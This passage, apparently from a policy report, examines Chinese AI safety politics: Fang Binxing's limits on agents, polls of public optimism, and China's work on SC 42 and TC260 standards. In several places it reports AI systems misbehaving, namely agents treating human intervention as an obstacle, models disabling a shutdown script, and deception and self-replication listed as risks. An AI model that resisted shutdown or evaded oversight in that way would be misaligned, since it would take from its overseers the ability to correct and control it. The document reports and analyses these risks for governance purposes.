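Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's Great Firewall, was bolder. In a speech on November 20, four days after the *Qiushi* article, he argued that an AI agent can be dangerous without being conscious. If it gives its goal more weight than its constraints, it may treat human intervention as an obstacle. He blamed reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards results and can weaken a model's respect for rules. The state-run site Guangming Online, in *如何给智能体划边界？* (2026), reports the four limits he proposed:

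- AI may plan for itself but not rewrite its ultimate goals.
- It may improve itself but not approve its own evolution.
- It may use resources but not expand its hold on them in a self-sustaining loop.
- It may use tools but not widen its own permissions.

Fang's second limit is stricter than anything in Xi's speech, because it would require a person to approve each step of self-improvement. State media still reported it favourably. Fang had not asked anyone to stop developing AI, and OpenAI is the only company the report names among his examples of misbehaving agents. He may have planned the speech long before the article appeared, so the timing does not show that *Qiushi* had encouraged him.

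### Slowing down for Chinese reasons

By December 2026, China's leaders had accepted much of what American safety researchers wanted, but not the demand that would hurt the country most.

| Idea | Official position in 2026 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of AI | Supports | Xi's July speech |
| Monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Supports | Xi's speech, *Qiushi* |
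| A US-China channel for AI incidents | Supports | September summit |
| Slower adoption of AI where many jobs are at risk | Supports | State Council guidelines, October |
| Slower development of frontier models | Has not supported; attacked Amodei's version | Foreign Ministry, *Global Times* |
| American limits on chip exports to China | Opposes | *Qiushi* |

The October guidelines show that Chinese officials do not object to every kind of slowdown. The State Council issued them less than six weeks after Guo's remarks and said they were needed to protect Chinese workers. No American had proposed them as part of a plan to stay ahead of China.

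No prominent Chinese expert is known to have publicly supported Amodei's proposal after the ministry's reply. The nearest precedents are the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement, and none of their Chinese signatories is known to have suffered for signing. But they signed before a Chinese spokesman had publicly attacked a call to slow down, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen to someone who signed a similar letter now.

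Experts who privately told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were interested in a slowdown could make a more acceptable case by starting from Xi's demand for human control. They could argue that any laboratory, Chinese or American, should pause if it cannot show that people could still stop its next model. They could also insist that Washington lift its chip restrictions as part of any agreement. This condition would answer the charge of helping the United States, although Washington would probably reject it.

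## Is the quiet explained by constraint or by conviction?

Some Chinese experts tell foreigners in private that they are interested in a slowdown, so at least a few people have concerns they don't share publicly. But an engineer or a chatbot user who never mentions the dangers of AI may be afraid to, or may not be worried.

Surveys suggest that most Chinese people genuinely like AI. Censorship better explains why the minority who worry about AI, or object to how the state uses it, are so rarely heard in public.

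### Five explanations

Researchers, journalists and executives have offered five main explanations, which lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of punishment | People express more worry when nobody can identify them, especially about the state's own use of AI |
| Sincere optimism | Private and public answers match, and similar countries with freer media are optimistic too |
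| Trust that the state can switch AI off | Officials worry more about misuse than loss of control, until an incident they can't contain |
| Cultural ideas about technology | Attitudes change slowly, and China differs from other fast-growing countries |
| Belief that Chinese models are not yet dangerous | Concern rises as Chinese models catch up, first among engineers |

Several of these explanations can be true of the same person. In September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a viral blog post about living alongside superhuman AI. Zhang (2026) translates parts of it in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu expected AI to match his own specialist programming within a year, and said he kept working because other companies would end his career anyway if he stopped. He broke off a remark about communism because he worried it would not get past the censors. He also sincerely believed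 that everyone should have cheap access to the best AI, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

### What the polls show

The comparison Yaqiu Wang cites comes from the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), an online survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025. In China, 69% of respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% in the United States.

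Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review from a Stanford University institute, uses a different poll. Between March 21 and April 4, 2025, the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks". More than 85% of Chinese respondents agreed, compared with less than 45% of Americans. Ipsos supplied the Chinese figures to Stanford separately, and they may not appear in Ipsos's own reports for that year.

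Ipsos (2026) repeated the question between March 20 and April 3, 2026, this time in 32 countries. In China, 85% agreed and 10% disagreed, compared with 38% and 48% in the United States. Agreement in China had been 78% in 2022 and 83% in 2024, so it stayed high while the models became far more capable.

These polls have weaknesses. Online surveys in emerging economies tend to reach younger, more urban and better-educated people, although the Melbourne researchers found that differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. Chinese respondents also seem unusually willing to agree with whatever statement a pollster gives them. In the 2026 Ipsos poll, 79% agreed that they didn't always trust AI tools but used them anyway, and 52% agreed that they trusted AI tools and so didn't check their work. At least 31% must have agreed with both statements, which are hard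 to reconcile.

A tendency to agree with survey statements can't explain all the optimism, because Chinese respondents are also optimistic when a question offers a choice of answers. When Ipsos asked whether AI would make their country's economy better, worse or no different, 77% of Chinese respondents chose "better", compared with 24% of Americans.

China is also less unusual than the comparison with the United States suggests. In the 2026 poll, 80% of Indians, 77% of Indonesians and 67% of South Koreans saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI. People in these countries can criticise AI much more freely than people in China. If censorship were the main source of Chinese optimism, China's figure should be well above all of theirs, but it is only five points above India's.

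Pollsters may not be able to ask everything in China. Ipsos reported results from 31 countries on whether people were comfortable with AI making political advertisements with realistic video. China was the only country missing, and Ipsos gave no reason. General questions about AI products may be easy to ask because they are harmless. If so, the polls are least informative about the opinions people have most reason to hide.

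### What elite students and researchers think

Two researchers affiliated with Peking University surveyed a group closer to the people who will build and govern Chinese AI. On April 18–20, 2024, they questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. The students were optimistic, though far from unanimous:

- 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society, and 7% disagreed.
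- 85% thought the Chinese government should regulate AI.
- 35% supported a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large-scale AI systems, and 43% opposed it.
- 17% thought AI might threaten the existence of the human race, and 64% disagreed.

Chinese students ranked misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human wishes, as a less likely cause of extinction than nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change or pandemics. American adults also ranked AI last in the poll that the researchers took the question from.

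In a separate question, the students ranked AI risks by how much each concerned them. Surveillance came first, with 27% of first-place votes. Existential risk came second in first-place votes, but fell to third, behind misinformation, when the researchers counted the full rankings.

The surveillance result is surprising because surveillance is among the subjects least tolerated in public. The students also had to give their WeChat IDs to receive a small payment, so they could not be sure of their anonymity. Some evidently named a sensitive concern anyway, perhaps partly because the question was about AI in general and did not mention the Chinese government.

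The gap between opinion and public debate is wider on the question of a pause. More than a third of these students supported one, but hardly anyone in China argues for it in public. A free debate would probably include a visible minority in favour. Support would still be lower than in the United States, where about 60% favoured a pause in similar polls. The survey predates the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

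Nobody appears to have published a large survey of whether Chinese AI researchers expect people to lose control of AI. The nearest substitutes are surveys about when very capable AI will arrive. The Center for Long-term AI, a Beijing group led by Yi Zeng, surveyed Chinese students and scholars in AI-related fields. It found that 76% thought "strong AI", which covers human-level AI and superintelligence, was achievable, though most did not expect it before 2050.

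In a 2016 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, AI researchers from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in about 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. The survey is old and its Asian respondents were not all Chinese, but it is evidence against the idea that Chinese researchers are quiet because they have always thought such machines were impossibly far off.

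### How to detect a hidden opinion

The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's private views in public because of social or political pressure. It goes further than self-censorship because the person says something untrue instead of staying silent, for instance by telling a pollster that they support surveillance when they don't.

A list experiment tries to measure this by letting people answer without revealing their opinion. Suppose a pollster randomly splits 1,000 people into two groups of 500. Each person in the first group sees three harmless statements, such as "I used a chatbot this week", and reports only how many are true. The second group does the same with those three statements plus a sensitive one, "The government is developing AI too fast". The average answer is 1.40 in the first group and 1.65 in the second.

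Since the groups are otherwise alike, the difference of 0.25 comes from the extra statement, so about 25% of people agree with it. If only 10% say so when the pollster asks directly, about 15% are hiding that view.

The method protects people because an answer of "two" doesn't reveal which two statements a person agrees with. The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all four. The estimates are also imprecise. With 500 people per group and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error in this example would be about 11 percentage points.

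Political scientists have used list experiments to study support for the Communist Party. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four in an online survey and reported in 2019 that direct questions overstated support for the regime by about 25 percentage points. In 2024, Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick reported that over 90% of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments.

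Careless answers could explain part of the drop, because people who pick a number at random pull the estimate towards 50%. If true support were 90% and a fifth of respondents answered at random, a list experiment would show about 82%. But the estimate would fall to 65% only if more than 60% of respondents answered at random, so fear probably explains much of the difference.

These results may not carry over to AI. Opposition to the Party is one of the most dangerous opinions a Chinese citizen can admit to, while admitting to a dislike of chatbots carries little risk. Xi says AI must stay under human control, so people who want to please the authorities might exaggerate their concern about AI. Many people may also have no firm opinion to hide. The findings are more relevant to questions about state surveillance or the government's plans for AI, where a critical answer is a criticism of the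 state.

The figures still allow a test of how much hidden opinion might matter. If Chinese respondents overstated their optimism about AI by 25 percentage points, the Melbourne figure would fall from 69% to 44% and the latest Ipsos figure from 85% to 60%, both still above the American figures. An overstatement of 40 points, the largest that Carter and her colleagues' results suggest, would erase the difference in the Melbourne survey but not in the Ipsos poll. The true overstatement is probably much smaller than either.

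### Yaqiu Wang: control, not consent

Yaqiu Wang accepts that many Chinese users are pragmatic and will readily adopt a cheap, useful tool, but objects to treating this as consent. In Wang's view, people can't meaningfully consent to a national AI policy if the state removes arguments against it and prevents critics from organising.

Wang's most striking example comes from a Halloween parade in Shanghai in November 2023, where police questioned a man dressed as a surveillance camera. The public never learned what happened to him. The next year, the authorities confined Halloween festivities to designated venues. Wang argues that open opposition to AI will struggle to emerge if people can protest against surveillance only through costumes.

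Political constraint convincingly explains the missing organisations and the missing criticism of the state, but it explains public opinion less well. Wang warns against taking Chinese acceptance of AI at face value, but the high optimism in India and Indonesia shows that a population can be optimistic about AI without Chinese-style censorship.

Wang's stronger argument is that censorship can change what people sincerely believe by limiting what they read. Someone who has never seen a good argument against facial recognition may honestly tell a pollster that they have no objection. No list experiment can test this argument, because the person would give the same answer in private, even though censorship had helped to produce it.

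This effect is probably stronger for surveillance than for extinction risk, because Chinese readers can read translations and summaries of the main Western warnings about superintelligence. Some of those who remain unworried are informed about the risk.

### Zilan Qian: optimism as a form of fear

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues in an essay for Asterisk that Chinese enthusiasm for AI is partly a fear of being left behind. She traces that fear to the 1990s, when the government exposed state-owned companies to market competition. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state-sector workers had lost their jobs.

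The industrial northeast was hit hardest. In Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, companies laid off half of the 300,000 industrial workers. Along with their wages, these workers lost the housing, medical care and childcare that a state employer typically provided. Meanwhile, the southeastern coast grew rich. Many people concluded that those who had lost their jobs were lazy or useless, and officials described the changes as inevitable.

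The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls the result a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush towards every new opportunity because they fear it will be the last. Qian sees the same behaviour in the more than 250,000 people who paid for basic AI courses in 2023. In 2026, crowds queued outside technology companies to have engineers install OpenClaw, an AI agent, despite official warnings about its security.

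Qian also criticises the polls for counting two different attitudes as optimism. People might say that AI has more benefits than drawbacks because they enjoy using it, or because they believe nobody can risk ignoring it.

The 2026 Ipsos results support much of this. In China, 83% of respondents said AI products made them excited and 40% said they made them nervous, so at least 23% felt both. About half (52%) thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, twice the American share. The share who used AI tools without always trusting them, 79%, was the largest of any country surveyed. Ipsos suggests that a fear of missing out or becoming irrelevant probably drives this behaviour worldwide.

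Qian suggests that respondents may accept personal losses for the good of the nation, but other results fit this explanation less well. In China, 71% of respondents expected AI to make their own job better, almost as many as expected it to improve the economy, and 40% were nervous about AI, compared with an international average of 50%. Workers in Thailand and Malaysia were even more likely than those in China to expect AI to replace them. Most people there were optimistic too, although neither country went through layoffs like China's.

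The fear of being left behind is therefore real but probably not specific to China. A better test of Qian's historical argument would compare families who suffered in the layoffs with families who prospered. If she is right, the families who suffered should be just as quick to adopt AI but more anxious about it. None of these polls breaks down its Chinese results that way.

Her argument also explains only part of the quiet. People who fear being left behind have a reason to learn to use AI and little reason to campaign against it. But they fear losing a job or status, which wouldn't necessarily make them worry about AI escaping human control.

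### Can the state just switch it off?

The New York Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says Silicon Valley's fears seem remote in China partly because Beijing could cut the power, shut down the internet and arrest those responsible if an AI system got out of control. Afra Wang told the newspaper that the Party can black out a city or take a phone from a person's hand, according to a Ukrainian summary by ZN.UA. Leaders with that much physical power may find it hard to fear a computer program.

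The Party has some reason for confidence, since it brought the internet under control and confined whole cities during the pandemic. But switching off an AI system only works if somebody notices the problem in time and knows where the system is running. Beijing also can't switch off a copy of an open Chinese model on a server in another country.

Chinese officials don't seem to rely completely on being able to switch AI off. The 2026 version of the national safety framework describes models that disabled a shutdown script. Confidence in the state may explain why some officials and members of the public feel calm, but not everyone who drafts the government's safety documents can share it.

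### Culture and history

openDemocracy's *Understanding China’s pragmatic AI optimism* offers a cultural explanation. Chinese schoolchildren learn that foreign powers plundered the country in the 19th century because it was slow to industrialise. Many older people also remember hunger. They therefore tend to see technology as a tool for escaping weakness and poverty, while Americans grew up with *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*.

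Stories may have influenced experts as well. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), Jordan Schneider, founder of the ChinaTalk newsletter, says that science fiction deeply shaped the people building AI in the West. Matt Sheehan adds that Americans interpret each new development as a sign of whether human-level AI is close, whereas China's leaders have not started from that conclusion. This could explain why the same incident causes much more alarm in California than in Beijing.

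However, some Chinese popular culture portrays AI as a threat. In *The Wandering Earth*, one of the country's most successful films, a space station's computer gives up on saving the planet and tries to stop an astronaut who hasn't. Indonesians, Peruvians and South Africans are also optimistic about AI, so China's history can't be the main reason it is more optimistic than the United States. A shared hope of becoming richer would explain more, although it is a weaker fit for Singapore, which is optimistic but already wealthy.

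### Are Chinese models too weak to worry about?

Eric Xu of Huawei gave a technical reason when he suggested on September 17, 2026 that Chinese AI might be too weak to show the risks that worry Americans. Reuters' *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet* (2026) quotes him as saying that American companies have massive computing power and that only they may know how advanced their models are. IT之家's *华为徐直军回应“美国同行呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026), citing Huawei's transcript, reports that most Chinese models, by contrast, are open and their progress is fairly transparent.

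Xu has an interest in the conclusion that China should speed up, because Huawei is China's main domestic supplier of the equipment needed to train AI, and faster development means more demand for that equipment. But Qian, who has no such interest, made a similar point. *‘Speed up their pace’* (Stan, 2026) quotes her as saying that people at American laboratories "may see more dangerous things" because progress there is faster.

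The evidence for a large gap is mixed. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led its closest Chinese rival by only 2.7% in March 2026. That comparison leaves out unreleased models, the ones Xu was talking about. Even so, models from DeepSeek and Moonshot have already behaved in some of the ways that alarm Americans.

Some Chinese companies may recognise the danger but expect others to deal with it. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a US think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers. He said they think American companies are solving the hard problems of alignment and security, and that they can build on the results. A company that believes this has little reason to raise the alarm, even if the censors would allow it.

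Immediate worries may also crowd out distant ones. Lee argues that a Chinese developer usually fears breaking the rules on political content more than a future catastrophe, because a violation could lose it business now. In this case the state influences what companies worry about without forbidding them to discuss catastrophic risk.

### Which silences would remain without censorship

The evidence does not support a single percentage for how much of the quiet is due to fear, but it does allow a rough division by subject:

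| Silence | Role of censorship and repression | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Criticism of state surveillance | Large | Would probably end quickly |
| Independent campaigns about AI | Large | Would probably appear, starting with jobs and privacy |
| Public calls to slow Chinese laboratories | Considerable | A vocal minority |
| Laboratory researchers' views on society | Unclear | Some would speak, and many would still prefer engineering |
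| Popular alarm about extinction | Small | Would mostly remain absent |

The top two rows are the most certain. Students named surveillance as their leading concern about AI, and the authorities have deleted posts by its best-known critic. Even under present controls, people also complain about AI when it affects them directly. In 2024, taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless taxis, as openDemocracy describes. A union or a public-interest lawyer could have turned such a complaint into a longer campaign.

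The quiet about a slowdown is harder to explain because several things discourage people from calling for one. Experts depend on the state, the Foreign Ministry has attacked the best-known American proposal, and many Chinese people sincerely want their country to catch up. Lifting censorship would remove only some of these obstacles. The students' answers suggest that perhaps a third of educated young people might support a pause, but supporting one in a survey is much easier than campaigning for it.

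The quiet about extinction is the clearest case of conviction rather than constraint. Chinese writers can already discuss the subject, but most students in the survey did not believe that AI threatened humanity. A serious accident involving a Chinese model would probably do more to change that view than a freer press would.

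## How China takes part in international AI standards bodies

Chinese specialists who say little in public about AI risk still work on it with foreign colleagues on the committees that write international technical standards. More than 100 of them have registered as experts with SC 42, the main international committee for AI standards. One of the documents they led is about keeping automated systems under control. The Chinese state coordinates this work, sets targets for it and approves who takes part.

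China is among the most active countries in SC 42 but does not run it, and most of the work its experts have led there is narrow and technical. China's work on frontier risks takes place mostly at home, in the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, and much of it is still only planned.

### How a standard is made

A technical standard is an agreed way to make, measure or manage something. An AI standard might define terms, describe how to test a model's accuracy, or list the steps a company should take to manage risk.

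SC 42 belongs jointly to two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Its work covers basic AI standards, data, trustworthiness and applications, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), its parent committee. Its members are national standards bodies, one for each country. A full international standard goes through four main steps:

1. A national body usually makes the proposal. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must approve it, and in a large committee at least five must promise to send experts.
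2. A working group writes the text. A convenor chairs the group, and an editor looks after the draft.
3. National bodies comment on successive drafts, and the working group responds to the comments.
4. The countries vote. Two-thirds of the participating countries that vote must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against.

Each country has one vote, however many experts it sends, but a larger delegation can write more of the drafts that other members respond to. Members settle most disputes before a formal decision. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) lists 34 resolutions from a meeting in Versailles, unanimous unless marked otherwise.

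Two other bodies also write AI standards, and they give governments and companies different roles:

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| SC 42 | Experts nominated by national standards bodies | National bodies, with one vote each |
| ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency | Governments, plus companies and institutes that join as members | Governments have the final say, usually by consensus |
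| IEEE, an engineers' association | Individual engineers or companies | The engineers or companies that join the ballot |

A Chinese company can submit a draft directly to the ITU, which approves many technical texts without a formal vote if nobody objects. At the IEEE, it can take part without a national delegation.

Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a law or contract can require it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a company has met certain legal requirements if its system follows the designated European standards. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A standard agreed in SC 42 can therefore influence the law in countries that had little part in writing the standard.

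A voluntary standard can become hard to avoid in China too. In October 2025 China published one for grading how well an organisation manages AI risk. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) that officials planned trial assessments in software, finance, internet services and the defence industry. SESEC expects large Chinese customers to start asking suppliers for such an assessment. A supplier that refused might lose the contract, even though the law does not require the assessment.

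### Who speaks for China

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), a government body, holds China's seat in ISO. For each international committee, a domestic "mirror committee" prepares China's comments and positions. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which belongs to the industry ministry, runs the secretariat of the mirror committee for SC 42. TC260 mirrors SC 27, the international committee on information security, according to *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) by ANSI, the private institute that represents the United States in ISO.

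According to SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025), China's AI mirror committee had 62 expert members and 602 member companies. The committee had registered 106 experts with SC 42, including 23 recruited in 2024.

Companies do much of the technical work, which they divide with the institutes. At a meeting that CESI held in Beijing in April 2026, Huawei reported on SC 42, the state think tank CAICT reported on the ITU, and Alibaba reported on the body that writes internet protocols. Officials from three ministries attended, and CESI presented the national strategy.

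The state also sets numerical targets. Under the industry ministry's 2024 guidelines, China was to publish at least 50 national and industry standards for AI by 2026 and take part in at least 20 international ones. The mirror committee's international group plans to submit more proposals, turn Chinese standards into international ones and seek leadership roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. Some local governments pay organisations that lead the development of an international standard. These targets and payments reward the number of documents, so they may encourage proposals that few people need.

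### Can a Chinese expert oppose the national position?

Under ISO's rules, experts in working groups formally act in a personal capacity, while delegates to plenary meetings speak for their country. American delegates must also present an agreed national position at plenaries, but a group of companies and other interested parties works it out, with the government as only one participant.

In practice, a Chinese expert needs approval from the state, through the Standardization Administration of China (SAC), to take part in international standards work. For example, SAC/TC265, China's superconductivity standards committee, keeps forms that its members use to apply to SAC to join a working group, attend a meeting or submit a proposal. An expert who publicly argued against a Chinese proposal would need SAC's approval again for the next project. In 2026, ANSI listed new draft measures on how Chinese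 organisations take part in ISO and IEC.

Open disagreement is easier at home, before China has settled its position. In April 2026 more than 80 Chinese experts reviewed ten drafts on AI chips and computing. One draft, on a common way to program different chips, received overwhelmingly negative comments because many major chipmakers could not meet its requirements. The critics had a commercial reason to object and were speaking in a specialist meeting, so they risked far less than they would have by criticising a policy in public.

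Chinese companies that vote against each other's preferred technologies in international standards bodies can face public anger at home, even without official punishment. In an early vote on 5G mobile phone standards in 2016, the Chinese computer maker Lenovo backed a technology favoured by the American company Qualcomm instead of one supported by Huawei. Two years later, Chinese internet users learned of the vote and accused Lenovo of betraying the country. Its founder, Liu Chuanzhi, had to defend the company publicly, although Huawei did not complain about the vote.

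Nobody has publicly documented a Chinese expert opposing China's position in SC 42. Working group discussions are mostly confidential, so it may have happened.

### How much of the work China leads

SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) has the most detailed recent figures for AI. The table compares them with figures for other countries, earlier years or all fields of technology.

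| Measure | China | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Running SC 42 | No chair or secretariat | ANSI runs the secretariat |
| Leading SC 42's working groups, December 2025 | 2 of 5 | Other countries lead 3 |
| SC 42 documents led and published by December 2025 | 6 | 5 more in development |
| ISO committees joined, all fields, November 2021 | 732 | UK 714, Germany 703 |
| Proposals to ISO and IEC, all fields, 2025 | 505 | About 436 in 2024 |
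| ISO and IEC standards led and published, all fields, 2025 | 285 | About 225 in 2024 |

The committee memberships come from SESEC's *Participation in ISO*, and the totals for 2025 from Li (2026), in *2025年我国标准国际化工作成效显著*, a Chinese newspaper report.

China provides the convenors of two of SC 42's five working groups, a large share for one country. One group works on data and the other on AI computing methods, and China also provides the second group's secretary. Convenors organise the discussion and judge when a group has reached agreement, but they can't approve a standard.

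Only two of the six published documents are full international standards. One covers data quality and the other covers knowledge engineering, the practice of recording expert knowledge in a form that computers can use. Two more are technical specifications, which committees use when a subject isn't ready for a full standard. The last two are technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements.

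The United States has a stronger position than China in the committees' leadership. According to ISO, Wael Diab chairs SC 42 until the end of 2027, and ANSI is its secretariat. JSA's *Resolutions Adopted by the Technical Management Board in 2026* (2026), a Japanese edition of ISO's decisions, shows that ANSI's nominee Laura Lindsay will chair the parent committee, JTC 1, from 2027 to 2029. Chinese experts lead JTC 1's groups on smart cities and drones, and were re-elected to both posts, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*.

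Some Chinese specialists also think their country's influence is limited. In *Research on the Development of International Standards of China*, Lu (2025) compared major countries' roles in international standards bodies and concluded that China's voice had grown but was still relatively weak. Lu works at a provincial standards institute and recommends more investment in the field, and so has some stake in that conclusion. But Lu also wants China to improve the quality of its participation, which suggests that the rising totals overstate its influence.

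### A Chinese-led document on human control

The document closest to the worries about loss of control is a technical specification called *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*. SESEC lists it among the documents that Chinese experts led. It took over two and a half years, from its first stage in August 2021 to a draft in October 2023 and publication on April 10, 2024 (AI Standards Hub, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, 2024).

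The proposal, which the British standards body published for comment as BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, began from the fact that people often can't fully explain what a neural network will do. Engineers should therefore decide in advance how somebody can step in. In a self-driving car, for example, they would have to work out:

- what the driver needs to know about the state of the car
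- at which points the driver can take over
- how long the handover takes and what it costs
- what happens if the car or the driver is unsure who is in control
- how to test all this before the car goes on sale

SC 42 kept this scope almost word for word. Most of the visible changes between the proposal and the introduction to ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) soften the language. In the proposal, designers "should" consider the exact points for a handover, while in the final version they "can". The proposal also said that a handover should be quick and simple, which the final version changed to "ideally". Committees often make such changes to get enough countries to agree.

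The final version also states that it "does not presuppose who or what is in charge of the controlling". The controller may be a person or another external agent, possibly a machine. Xi's formula is that AI must always stay under human control, so this Chinese-led document is looser than the Chinese leadership's position. It is engineering guidance, and there is little sign that its drafters used it to spread an official slogan.

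Its approach works best for systems that behave like machines with known states, because an engineer must be able to observe what the system is doing and then change it. A model that hid its actions or disabled a shutdown script would undermine both steps. The contents list has no section on deception or resistance. SC 42 approved the project before ChatGPT existed, so the drafters had little reason to plan for such behaviour.

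Canada has adopted the specification as a national document, according to AI Standards Hub's *CSA ISO/IEC TS 8200*. China's use of it is less clear. In July 2025, the mirror committee's international group reported adopting two important SC 42 standards, on terminology and management systems, but did not mention this specification.

### One text for the world and another for China

Chinese experts are also leading work on an SC 42 specification on the risks of generative AI. In December 2025, experts from Alibaba Cloud who were helping to write it proposed a Chinese national standard on the same subject. They planned to borrow the international framework but said its technical specifications were unlikely to be directly applicable in China. SESEC expected the Chinese version to differ too much from the international text to count as even a modified adoption.

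SESEC does not report which specifications would have to change. The duty to uphold core socialist values is a likely one, because no other country requires it of AI developers. If so, the drafters are keeping China's political rules in the domestic version instead of trying to put them into the international one. SC 42 would be unlikely to accept them anyway, since two-thirds of the voting countries would have to agree.

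Most of the Chinese experts at the meeting supported the national standard, and many wanted to publish it before the international one was finished. They hoped to give the domestic industry an early set of rules.

### The facial recognition proposals

The best-known fear about Chinese AI standards concerns the ITU. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked documents in which Chinese companies proposed international standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards* names the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned operator China Telecom.

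The companies had a commercial motive. According to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019), the standards would let different companies' surveillance products work together. Developing countries often turn ITU standards into policy, so a company whose products already met them would have an advantage there. Segal (2019), in the US Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week Review*, also saw the proposals as a way to open new markets.

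Critics objected to both the product and its origin. China's surveillance industry had grown partly by supplying the state with tools for its repression of the Uyghurs, and the United States had already blacklisted ZTE and Dahua. A standard that makes cameras easier to combine helps governments build large surveillance networks, even if its text contains nothing political.

The ITU has published several standards on video surveillance, but no public account traces the leaked drafts to a decision. The case therefore shows what Chinese companies wanted in 2019, but not whether they got it or whether any country bought more Chinese cameras as a result.

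### What TC260 is working on

Most of China's AI safety standards come from a committee called TC260. On March 20, 2026, it set up a working group just for AI safety. Before then, a group that also covered other new technologies, such as quantum computing, did most of this work.

Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory chairs the new group. Concordia AI lists its four vice-chairs, who come from:

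- CNCERT, the national team that responds to cybersecurity emergencies
- CAICT
- a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police
- the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which foreign researchers have linked to the Ministry of State Security

The group's leadership reflects the two meanings of *anquan*, safety and security. A scientist who studies how to keep advanced models safe leads the group, and three of the four deputies come from bodies that deal with hackers, crime or threats to the state. These bodies have relevant skills, since a model that breaks into a network is a cybersecurity problem as well as a loss of control. But they may be more interested in misuse and political content than in whether a future model would deceive its developers.

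In April 2026 TC260 published six priorities for the year:

- sorting AI applications by level of risk
- assessing how well organisations handle AI security
- services that imitate people
- AI agents
- safety guardrails, which restrict what a model can do
- data security and personal information

None of the six names loss of control, though the work on agents and guardrails could cover part of it. TC260's documents have treated frontier risks unevenly:

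| Document | Status | Frontier risks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical document on generative AI, February 2024 | Guidance for companies' self-assessments | Asks providers to watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons |
| Draft national standard based on it, May 2024 | Draft | Did not specify them |
| AI Safety Standards System 1.0, January 2025 | Draft plan for 24 current and future standards | Proposes new standards on loss of control and alignment |
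| Priorities for 2026 | Work plan | Agents and guardrails only |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Guidance | Covers them at length |

*AI Policy in China*, a talk by Ng of Concordia AI, says that a February 2024 document warned about deception and self-replication but gave companies no concrete way to test for them, and that the warning was then dropped from the draft of the more authoritative national standard. The reason may have been practical, since a standard needs tests that a company can pass or fail, and in 2024 there were no agreed tests for deception.

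The January 2025 plan was meant to fill some of these gaps. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), it proposed a guide to building guardrails against loss of control, though it was unclear whether anyone had started writing the guide. As of April 2026, TC260 had not updated the plan to match the 2025 version of the safety framework. An updated plan with deadlines for the loss of control standards would be better evidence of progress than another framework.

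In February 2026, CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark, which had a narrower focus in 2025. The tests it announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the expanded benchmark.

TC260 also competes with an AI standards committee that the industry ministry set up in December 2024, which has a group for safety and governance. The new committee's plans include standards on interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its answers) and on the safety of AI agents. SESEC thinks it may also compete with CESI's mirror committee for influence. Chinese standards policy is therefore less unified than the national targets suggest.

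### Commercial ambition or a campaign to export rules?

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Chinese AI rules have the Communist Party's political preferences built in, citing a CAICT benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", such as territorial claims. They warn that if other countries copied such rules, Chinese companies could export their models more easily, while American companies would face higher costs and awkward political choices. They want the United States to take a larger part in international AI governance instead of leaving it to China.

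Others think American officials exaggerate the threat. In 2023 Matt Sheehan and Jacob Feldgoise of the Carnegie Endowment argued that these officials often misunderstand how China takes part in setting technical standards. On this view, Chinese influence has grown partly because Chinese companies have become technically stronger, and it is hard for one country to control committees that decide by consensus.

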